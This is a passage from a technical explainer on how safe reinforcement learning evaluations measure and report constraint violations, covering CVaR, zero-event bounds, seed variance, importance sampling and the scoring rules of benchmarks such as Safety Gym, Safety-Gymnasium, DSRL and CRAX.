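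Weights can also level off as violations add up over an episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends there, and scores a policy by how likely it is to survive. In a simplified version, each unit-step of exceedance ends the episode with probability p, so P fails in a share 0.2p of its episodes and Q in a share 0.02(1 − (1 − p)^100). At p = 1%, P fails in 0.2% of episodes and Q in 1.3%. At p = 50%, P fails in 10% and Q in 2%. The ranking switches at about p = 10%.

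Milosevic and colleagues prove that the summed cost can grow without limit while a survival score stays the same, so a good survival score does not in general guarantee a low total. They argue that the choice between them should depend on the application. Summed cost suits a budget such as fuel or total exposure, while survival suits limits on joint torque or muscle use in a walking body, where a violation signals that the gait is deteriorating.

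One objection to weighted scores is that they hide value judgements. A reader who sees that P scored 20 and Q scored 2,000 cannot tell that someone decided to treat one of Q's violations as equal to a thousand of P's. This is a serious problem when the weights compare different people's injuries, or injury with property damage.

Plain counts have the same problem, because they also contain weights. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its safety penalty adds one point each for too high a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, for blood lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, and for oxygen saturation of 88% or less. By default, too much of the drug therefore counts as much as too little oxygen, though a doctor might well consider one worse than the other.

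In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose expressing costs in money. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit large enough to cover the damage a robot may cause. A score in money has a meaning outside the experiment and shows how different costs are weighed against each other, although people may still disagree about the price of an injury. Majumdar and Pavone prefer this to adjusting an abstract cost function until the robot behaves cautiously, which they say can turn into "cost function hacking".

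Publishing the unweighted components answers the objection more directly. P has 20 violations of one step and 1 unit each, and Q has two violations of ten steps and 10 units each. Readers can apply their own weights to these figures, which they could not recover from a total of 200. The sepsis benchmark includes separate measures of the share of safe time, the duration of violations, the peak value and the exceedance summed over time.

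Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report violation rate and magnitude separately in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They developed a new way to adjust the penalty on cost during training and tested it on a simulated race car. Removing one part of the method left a violation rate of 54% and an average violation magnitude of 15.2. Removing another part left a higher rate, 65%, but a smaller magnitude, 14.0. The gaps are modest, but a single weighted score would have hidden that the two measures rank these versions differently.

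When the components favor different controllers, they don't determine which one to use, and a developer can put whichever component looks best in the headline. Choosing the weight before the test prevents the developer from picking it to suit the result. Publishing the relative weight at which the ranking switches, which is ten for P and Q, also helps because an operator then only has to judge whether one of Q's violations is more or less than ten times as bad as one of P's.

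### Value at risk and CVaR

Measures of the worst cases start with one number per episode, Z, which here is the episode's summed exceedance. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that no more than a share α of episodes exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{\,z : \Pr(Z > z) \le \alpha\,\}$$

At the 5% level, P's VaR is 1, because 20% of its episodes exceed zero and none exceeds 1. Q's VaR is 0, because only 2% of its episodes exceed zero. Requiring VaR to be zero is therefore the same as capping the share of unsafe episodes at α.

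VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. Q's two unsafe episodes could be a thousand times worse and its VaR would still be 0. In a similar example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so choosing the lower VaR would mean choosing the controller with a 20% chance of a catastrophic cost.

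VaR can also understate the risk of a fleet. If an operator runs three independent copies of Q, the chance that at least one has a bad episode is 5.9%, so the VaR of their combined exceedance at the 5% level is 100, even though each copy has a VaR of 0. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of such measures, explains that VaR lacks subadditivity, the property that a combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Majumdar and Pavone consider this property essential for most decisions about risk. They concede that its meaning is less clear when the costs belong to one movement, such as a humanoid's lean and gaze direction, because the robot cannot perform the two separately.

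Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. In a test of 100 episodes with α = 5%, it is the average of the five worst. P's five worst episodes each score 1, so its CVaR is 1. Q's score 100, 100, 0, 0 and 0, so its CVaR is 40. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) gives the standard definition as a minimum over a threshold s:

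$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_s \left( s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - s,\, 0)\big] \right)$$

For Q, the best threshold is s = 0. Z averages 2, so the result is 2/0.05 = 40. For P, the best threshold is s = 1, which no episode exceeds, so the result is 1.

The common shortcut of averaging the episodes beyond the VaR fails when many episodes have the same score. For Q, whose VaR is 0, averaging the episodes strictly above the VaR gives 100, and averaging those at or above it gives 2. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) specifies the correct definition, which includes only enough episodes at the cutoff to fill the tail. For Q, that means including three of the 98 safe episodes.

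CVaR is subadditive. For the three copies of Q it is about 102, less than three times 40. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014. Majumdar and Pavone also warn against another popular measure, the average cost plus a multiple of its variance. If one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, the first is never worse. But its costs are more spread out, so its average plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, and the worse controller looks safer.

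Choosing α also takes judgement. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020) describes how CVaR moves from the average at α = 100% towards the worst case as α approaches zero. For Q, CVaR is 2 at α = 100%, 20 at 10%, 40 at 5% and 100 at 2% or below.

When costs cannot be negative, CVaR lies between the average and the average divided by α, so at α = 10% it can be at most ten times the average. Tetteh and Fleming found a policy almost exactly at that maximum. On a task in which a simulated robot pushes a box, its average cost was 20, within the limit of 25, but its CVaR was 204, which is slightly more than ten times the average because of rounding. Practically all of the cost must have come from the worst tenth of the episodes. An average cost of 2.5 or less would have guaranteed a CVaR within 25.

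CVaR reflects only what Z measures. Tetteh and Fleming's tasks assign a fixed cost to each kind of violation at each step, so the 204 reflects how long the robot was in violation, not how severely. The CVaR of unsafe steps per episode is 1 for P and 4 for Q, while the CVaR of summed exceedance is 1 for P and 40 for Q. Tetteh and Fleming also caution that training methods often apply CVaR to a prediction of discounted future cost from the current state. A developer who trained a controller with CVaR therefore still has to measure CVaR over complete episodes.

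### When CVaR differs from the maximum, and how many episodes it needs

CVaR equals the maximum when every episode in the tail is equally bad, as with P at the 5% level. Its estimate also equals the observed maximum when the tail contains only one episode, as it does at the 1% level in a test of 100 episodes. Otherwise CVaR is lower than the maximum. For example, Q's worst episode scores 100, but Q's CVaR at the 5% level is 40.

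The gap between the maximum and CVaR can be much larger when one outcome is extremely rare. Suppose that Q also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an episode that scores 10,000. The maximum rises from 100 to 10,000, but CVaR at the 5% level rises only from 40 to about 60. If such an episode would kill someone, CVaR averages the outcome that matters most with much milder ones. The maximum has the opposite drawback, because it ignores probability. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car planned only around the worst case would never leave the garage.

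Estimating CVaR takes many episodes because only a small share of them enter the average. If Q's true rate of bad episodes were 2%, its true CVaR would be 40. About 13% of repeated 100-episode tests would contain no bad episodes and give an estimated CVaR of 0. About 14% would contain at least four and give an estimate of 80 or more. The standard deviation of the estimate would be about 28 with 100 episodes and about 6 with 2,000.

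*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) derives a guarantee for the cost at a single step, and the same argument works for any bounded quantity measured once per episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$\frac{R}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. With 100 episodes and α and δ both at 5%, this margin is 2.7 times R, so it is wider than the whole range and guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of R takes about 74,000 episodes. The corresponding guarantee for a plain average needs about 185.

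That 400-fold difference is pessimistic, because the guarantee has to hold for any distribution of costs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), which studies how much data a learning algorithm needs, gives the intuition that the requirement should grow by a factor of 1/α, or 20 at the 5% level. Most evaluations don't allow for even a 20-fold increase. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that each of their estimates averages only ten tail episodes. The CVaR of 204 in the pushing task is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 139 between them. Some of that spread comes from real differences between the trained policies, and ten tail episodes per run are too few to show how much.

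## What few or zero observed violations can show

A small test limits what a count of violations can show, even when the count is zero. A controller with no violations in 60 episodes could still violate its safety limit in about one episode in 20.

### The upper bound after zero violations

Suppose that a controller breaks its limit in a share r of episodes, and that the episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chance of a violation in another. Each episode is safe with probability 1 − r, so all n episodes are safe with probability (1 − r)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

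$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small.

| Episodes, all safe | Upper bound on the violation rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Statisticians call 3/n the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies have to use it when a suspected side effect never appeared in their trials. Replacing the 0.05 gives the bound at other confidence levels, about 4.6/n at 99% and 0.7/n at 50%.

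A count of zero also depends on how well the test could detect violations. When a drug trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of controllers. A sensor that takes 60 readings a second can miss a force spike of a few milliseconds, and a ten-second episode cannot show whether a motor overheats after an hour.

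A controller with no violations is also harder to compare with a baseline that has some, because the relative reduction is 100% and the usual formulas for its confidence interval don't work. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that researchers often take this to mean their sample was too small, although zero events in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference.

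When a controller has no observed violations, the strength of the evidence that it is safer than the baseline depends on how many violations the baseline had. Suppose that both systems have the same exposure, violations are rare and independent, and the baseline has all k of them. Then, with 95% confidence, the controller's true share of the violations is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For k = 20, the limit is 14%, so the reduction is at least 84%. For k = 3, the limit is 63%, so the controller's true rate could be 70% higher than the baseline's, even though the observed reduction is 100%.

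### Telling 20 violations from 16

When the count is above zero, a confidence interval has a lower end as well. A standard formula, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where r̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the invented controller with violations in 20 of 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. An operator who runs it for 10,000 episodes a day should therefore expect somewhere between 130 and 310 unsafe ones.

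The rule-based controller in that example had 16 unsafe episodes, which gives an interval of 1.0% to 2.6% for its rate. The two controllers' rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6. If the controllers were equally safe, a gap of four or more episodes would appear in over half of such tests.

Because both controllers ran the same 1,000 episodes, a paired test can be more sensitive. It counts only the episodes in which exactly one controller broke the limit. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the learned controller failed in all 16 episodes in which the rule-based one failed, and in four others. If the controllers were equally safe, four differences would all be in the same direction 12.5% of the time, so even this result would miss the conventional 5% threshold. An unpaired test needs about 17,000 episodes per controller for an 80% chance of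 detecting a true difference between 2% and 1.6%.

### Seeds, checkpoints and reused tests

These intervals describe one trained network. They are enough for an operator who installs exactly that network, but a claim about a training method also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. Training depends on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and two seeds can produce very different policies from the same method.

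Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten networks with each of eight methods and tested every network in 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated drone flies a loop under a ceiling. The networks trained with Constrained Policy Optimization were safe in 70.0% of their 10,000 episodes, but the worst of the ten was safe in none of its 1,000. Treating the episodes as independent would give an interval of 69% to 71% for the overall rate. Yun and colleagues instead used the ten networks' separate results to calculate an interval for the average of the middle half of the networks. That average was 83%, and its interval runs from 33% to 100%.

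A standard formula for clustered data shows how much information is lost. With K networks and m episodes each, the effective number of independent episodes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same network. If ρ is 0.1, ten networks with 1,000 episodes each provide as much information about the method as 99 independent episodes. Running more episodes per network can never raise this above K/ρ, or 100.

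The zero-event bound also applies to trained networks. If all ten networks trained with a method pass a test, the method could still produce a failing network in up to 26% of training runs. With three networks, the bound is 63%.

Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, can make a result look better than it is. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 10%, and a developer tests each in 20 new episodes. The chance that at least one shows no violations is 93%. Publishing that zero as the result would mislead readers, but testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes the bias. Yun and colleagues used ten-episode evaluations to choose a checkpoint for each seed and then ran the 1,000 test episodes.

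The same bias arises when developers adjust a method's settings using the results they later publish. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, present FOCAL, a method that learns from recorded data. At each step it generates several possible actions, discards those that a second network predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. They tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate actions on five tasks and chose 16 based on the results, which reappear in their main comparison. All four settings met the cost limit on all five tasks, so FOCAL would have passed there with any of them. But for a simulated hopping robot, the average cost was 40% of the limit with one candidate and zero with 16.

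### Two test protocols from 2026

The two papers used very different amounts of testing.

| | Keswani and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method and task | 3 | 10 |
| Test episodes per run | 20 | 1,000 |
| Test episodes in total | 60 | 10,000 |
| Condition for "safe" | Average cost within the limit | No unsafe step in the episode |
| Results for the worst network | No | Yes |
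| Largest violation | No | Yes |
| Upper bound if every episode is safe and independent | 4.9% | 0.03% |

FOCAL met the cost limit on all 26 of its tasks under the scoring rule of the DSRL benchmark. One task, in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards, shows how little three runs can establish. FOCAL's average cost on this task was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs, each with its own network. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures are possible only if two of the networks had costs near zero and the third had a cost about 1.9 times the limit. One of the three networks therefore exceeded the limit, even though their average cost was below it.

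FOCAL's average cost was 0.00 on ten tasks. In one of them, a car has to drive in circles without leaving a safe region. Keswani and colleagues also used this task in a 6,000-step evaluation of how well the second network predicts violations, and in that evaluation the car did leave the region. Their error rates imply that about one step in six either was a violation or came before one in the same episode. The zero in the main results therefore does not hold for every evaluation of the method. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at every step, and that their results show empirical safety under the benchmark's rule.

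Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, comes with a proof. The method first trains a backup policy that can bring the drone safely back to a hover. During flight, a filter simulates this backup manoeuvre at every step and changes the main network's action only as much as needed to keep the manoeuvre available. The proof requires an accurate model of how the drone moves, with no randomness. The test is demanding because the loop the drone has to follow rises to 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling.

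| Method, drone task | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, worst network | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| Lagrangian penalty | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 0 |
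| Two earlier methods with safety filters | 100% | 100% | 0 |

PS2-RL also followed the loop most closely, with a typical position error of 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m to 3.71 m for the other methods that were always safe. Its safety depends on the filter. When Yun and colleagues switched the filter off in the network that tracked the loop best, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes.

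The high-penalty method shows why the number of episodes matters. If a controller is safe in 99.9% of episodes, a 60-episode test has a 94% chance of finding no violations. In a second task, in which a simulated vehicle has to stay in its lane, the high-penalty networks and PS2-RL were both safe in all 10,000 episodes, but only PS2-RL has a proof to support that result.

Without the proof, 10,000 drone episodes with no violations would be weaker evidence of safety than they sound. Each episode lasts about 2.1 seconds, so the whole test covers less than six hours of flight. Even if every episode were independent, the bound would allow one violation every two hours of flight. The drone also always starts within about 10 cm of the same point on each axis, and only from positions where the backup manoeuvre works. Yun and colleagues later added two walls to the task and again found no violations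 in 10,000 episodes. In that experiment, all ten networks shared one backup policy and the same 1,000 starting states, so the episodes were not independent.

### Why the largest violation grows with the test

The largest violation observed tends to grow as a test continues, at a rate that depends on how quickly larger violations become rarer. Suppose the size of the largest violation in each episode follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 unit. For the same controller, the maximum then averages about 4.7 units over 60 episodes and 9.8 units over 10,000. If a violation twice as large is instead only four times as rare, the typical maximum grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is about 13 times as large in the longer test.

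Yun and colleagues ran the same number of episodes for every method, so readers can compare the methods' maximums. To compare them with the maximum from a 60-episode test, an evaluator could repeatedly draw 60 episodes at random from the 10,000 and average the largest violations across draws.

If episodes are independent and conditions do not change, the share of future episodes that exceed the maximum observed in n test episodes is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for zero violations. After 60 test episodes, up to 4.9% of future episodes could be worse than any in the test, and the observed maximum does not limit how much worse.

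### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the zero-event bound to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

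At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The test of 275 million miles without a death would also reject many good cars. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the estimate would require about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

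The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large is already in use by the public, and its developers will probably change the software many times in that time. Miles driven with old software are only indirect evidence about the new version.

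### Importance sampling and deliberate searches for failures

Developers can reduce the amount of testing by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use. To recover the normal violation rate, they then have to give each violation a weight. This is called importance sampling:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here u_i is 1 if episode i contains a violation and 0 otherwise, f(x_i) is the probability of the episode's conditions in normal use, and g(x_i) is their probability in the test.

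Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in one flight out of 1,000 and breaks its limit in 20% of those flights and in no others (the numbers are invented). Its true violation rate is 0.02%, and 1,000 ordinary flights have an 82% chance of showing no violations. If the developer instead simulates a strong gust in half of the 1,000 flights, about 100 will contain a violation. The raw rate of 10% is 500 times too high. Each violation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. Its standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 flights for the same precision.

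The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed frequencies. If strong gusts actually occur in one flight out of 100, the true rate is ten times the estimate. A single unexpected failure can also dominate the result. One violation in a calm flight, with a weight of about 2, would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. If the test included no calm flights, it could not detect such failures, and the weights could not correct for them.

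An evaluation can also search deliberately for failures. An optimization program changes the wind, the starting position or the behaviour of other vehicles to make the violation as large as possible, using each result to choose the next trial. If 50 of 1,000 trials end in a violation, the 5% measures how well the search worked. The program may have found the same weakness 50 times, and a longer search could give a very different percentage. Reweighting the trials to estimate how often violations occur in normal operation requires the probability with which the program chose each trial, which many search methods do not provide.

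A search for violations can disprove a claim of zero violations with one example, and it can show which conditions an importance-sampling test should include more often. A search that finds no violations does not give a 3/n bound on the violation rate, because its trials are not independent draws from normal use.

A percentage reduction in failures can mislead when the test situations were chosen because the old controller failed in them. Suppose a developer collects 200 situations in which the old controller fails, and the new one fails in 60 of them. The reduction is 70%, but the old controller's failure rate is 100% only because the developer selected the situations that way. The new controller may also fail in situations that the old one handled safely, none of which are in this set.

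## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks score violations

Researchers usually compare safe reinforcement learning methods on a benchmark, a public suite of test tasks with a scoring rule. The same behaviour can get very different scores under different rules, so readers need to know the rule to work out how many violations remain.

### Safety Gym's scoring rule

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and later benchmarks still use many of its tasks and conventions. The software that links it to its physics simulator lost support after 2021, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a successor.

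Safety Gym has 18 tasks with safety constraints. Three robots (a simple one that slides across a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) move to goals, press buttons or push a box, among either a few obstacles or many. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step, such as one in which the robot enters a hazard zone or knocks a fragile vase, has a cost of 1, so the average cost per episode is the average number of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d at 25 in their experiments.

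Costs differ widely between tasks, so Ray and colleagues put them on a common scale before averaging. They divide by the results of PPO, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward and ignores cost. For a policy with average cost J, the normalised violation is

$$\bar M = \frac{\max(0,\; J - d)}{J_{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

The full formula also keeps the denominator above one millionth to prevent division by zero. Only the excess over the limit counts, so a policy with 25 unsafe steps per episode and a policy with none both score zero.

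A separate score, the cost rate, is the average cost per step over all of training. Ray and colleagues divide it by PPO's cost rate without subtracting the limit. PPO itself scores 1 on every normalised measure by definition. The constrained algorithms had these averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task:

| Algorithm | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate | Normalised return |
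|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

### Decoding a score of 0.026

Suppose PPO has 75 unsafe steps per episode on some task (an invented figure), 50 over the limit of 25. A policy with a normalised violation of 0.026 is over the limit by 0.026 × 50 = 1.3 steps, so it has 26.3 unsafe steps per episode. Its excess is 97% smaller than PPO's, but it has only 65% fewer unsafe steps in total. CPO's score of 0.593 would correspond to 54.7 unsafe steps on the same task, 27% fewer than PPO.

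The total reduction depends on how far PPO was over the limit:

| PPO's unsafe steps per episode | Unsafe steps at a score of 0.026 | Reduction in excess | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.1 | 97% | 16% |
| 75 | 26.3 | 97% | 65% |
| 225 | 30.2 | 97% | 87% |

The policy in the last row has the most unsafe steps of the three but also the largest reduction in total.

The published 0.026 is an average, and individual policies may have done much worse. The average would be the same if a tenth of the training runs scored 0.26 and the rest scored zero. On the task where PPO has 75 unsafe steps, each of those higher-scoring runs would have 38. CPO's scores varied widely between robots. Its 0.593 is the average of 0.353 for the sliding robot, 0.361 for the car and 1.065 for Doggo, so with Doggo it exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which ignores safety.

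A robot that achieves very little can also get a low violation score. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised violation of 0.021 but a normalised return of 0.0.

The normalised cost rate is easier to interpret because it is one minus a relative reduction. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.245 means that, averaged over tasks, it had about 75% fewer unsafe steps per training step than PPO. This figure describes the whole of training rather than the finished policy. A run that stays exactly at the limit in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, so it would contain 250,000 unsafe steps over the ten million steps used to train each of the two simpler robots.

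### The case for Safety Gym's rule

Besides normalised scores, Ray and colleagues plot unnormalised return, cost and cost rate for all 18 tasks, with a dashed line at the limit, so a reader can estimate the number of unsafe steps. They also rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward. For averages over tasks, they relax this rule and accept a violation "within noise of zero".

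Their main finding, that Lagrangian penalties kept costs near the limit more reliably than CPO did, also holds when the normalised scores are converted back to raw costs. In the invented example, 26.3 unsafe steps is still less than half of 54.7. The normalisation is misleading mainly to readers who mistake 0.026 for the share of violations that remain.

Ray and colleagues justify a limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make a system usefully safer. This is reasonable for a motor that tolerates some heat, but less convincing for a hazard zone, where each step inside may be another chance of harm. Their argument for the cost rate is closer to the hazard zone case. They count all costs during training, including those below the limit, because equal totals usually carry equal risk.

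The cost rate misses oscillation around the cost limit, because costs below the limit cancel those above it. A much longer training run can also average away a bad start.

### Dividing by a baseline or by the limit

If the target cost d is zero, Safety Gym's formula reduces to the policy's cost divided by PPO's. Zhao and colleagues use this ratio in GUARD, with a target cost of zero and TRPO as the baseline. A score of 0.026 in GUARD therefore means that the policy's cost is 97% lower than TRPO's.

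A normalised cost also changes when the baseline gets worse. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight "ghosts" that move towards the robot, and the cost of TRPO, the baseline, rose for every type of robot. They concluded from normalised costs for one simple robot that most algorithms learned safer behaviour under the harder constraint. But if TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 40 and another algorithm's rises from 5 to 10 (invented numbers), the second algorithm's normalised cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though its raw cost has doubled. Raw costs are therefore needed to tell whether an algorithm's behaviour became safer.

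Ji and colleagues instead divide each cost by the cost limit, which they set at 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. A reader can recover the raw cost by multiplying by 25, without knowing a baseline. For example, a score of 1.50 is a cost of 37.5 per episode.

They nevertheless summarise some of their results as a percentage reduction. On six tasks in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost for going too fast, they report that PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% compared with PPO, while losing 45% of the reward. Their appendix gives the average costs per episode:

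| Robot | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 943.6 | 5.4 | 99% |
| Half-cheetah | 933.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Hopper | 543.1 | 22.3 | 96% |
| Humanoid | 959.8 | 19.0 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 171.2 | 27.7 | 84% |
| Walker | 899.8 | 4.9 | 99% |
| Average | 741.8 | 13.2 | 98% |

The 98% compares the two averages in the last row. The swimmer still exceeded the limit after an 84% reduction. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the running tasks. This is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but not of every task. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.4 overall, just within the limit, but its cost with the humanoid was 59.9. PPO-Lagrangian did worse on the navigation tasks, exceeding the limit on 15 of the 40.

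Ji and colleagues also compare their code with other implementations of the same algorithms by dividing average normalised reward by average normalised cost. This ratio lets higher reward offset higher cost. A policy with all of PPO's reward and twice the permitted cost scores 0.5, as does one with a quarter of PPO's reward and half the permitted cost.

Their comparison also shows how much a baseline's results depend on who wrote the code. On a task in which the sliding robot drives to goals, their version of PPO-Lagrangian had a cost 1.50 times the limit, while OpenAI's older version stayed at 0.77 times the limit and earned more reward. A new method with a cost at the limit would therefore have a cost 33% lower than their version's and 30% higher than OpenAI's.

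The DSRL benchmark (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), for methods that learn from recorded data, also divides a policy's cost by the limit and counts the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. Keswani and colleagues use a limit of 10 on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and 5 on the others. The same behaviour can therefore have different normalised costs depending on the limit. In Ji and colleagues' results for a car driving to goals, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 9.84, which is 0.39 under a limit of 25 but would be 0.98 under a limit of 10.

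Averages over tasks can also hide a high cost on a single task. LSPC, an earlier method in Keswani and colleagues' comparison, had a normalised cost of 2.06 on a task in which a car has to drive fast, and at most 0.29 on each of the other seven tasks. Its average over all eight is 0.32, which looks comfortably safe.

### Pass rates and overshoot

A pass rate avoids this kind of averaging, because a very low cost on one task cannot offset a violation on another. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which makes large numbers of training runs practical. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A policy counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. The benchmark also counts an algorithm's "wins", the tasks on which it earned the most reward of all the safe algorithms.

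| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Wins, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |

PPO-PID adjusts the Lagrangian penalty with a formula from control engineering. P3O raises its penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can change the policy.

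A pass rate counts a small violation the same as a large one. On the easiest version of a task in which a robot drives to goals, with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS failed with 25.1 and PPO failed with 100.4. Near misses are common because the algorithms earn more reward by using up the permitted cost. At the middle level of difficulty, PPO-PID failed four of eight tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. A 6% tolerance would have raised its pass rate there from 50% to 100%.

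A Pareto comparison has no such cutoff. It rules out a policy only if another policy has at least as much reward and no more cost, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. On the same goal-reaching task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a lower cost than PPO, which earned 36.6, so PPO is ruled out. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a slightly lower cost than FOCOPS, so neither rules out the other. One weakness of this method is that a robot that stands still at zero cost stays in the comparison unless another policy earns more reward at zero cost.

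Without safety training, PPO stayed within the limit on three of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and had the highest reward of any safe policy on two of them. Safety Gym's formula would fail on these three because it divides by PPO's excess cost, which is zero. With the denominator at its minimum of one millionth, a policy with a cost of 26 would score a million.

Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far each method went over the limit during training:

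$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(0,\; J(t) - d\big)\, dt$$

Here J(t) is the average cost per episode at time t, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. This measure adds up only the amounts above the limit, so it reveals oscillation that Safety Gym's cost rate averages out. A policy that spends half its training at a cost of 5 and half at 45 has an overshoot of 0.4, while one that stays at 25 has an overshoot of zero. The benchmark records costs only once every million steps, so faster swings may still average out.

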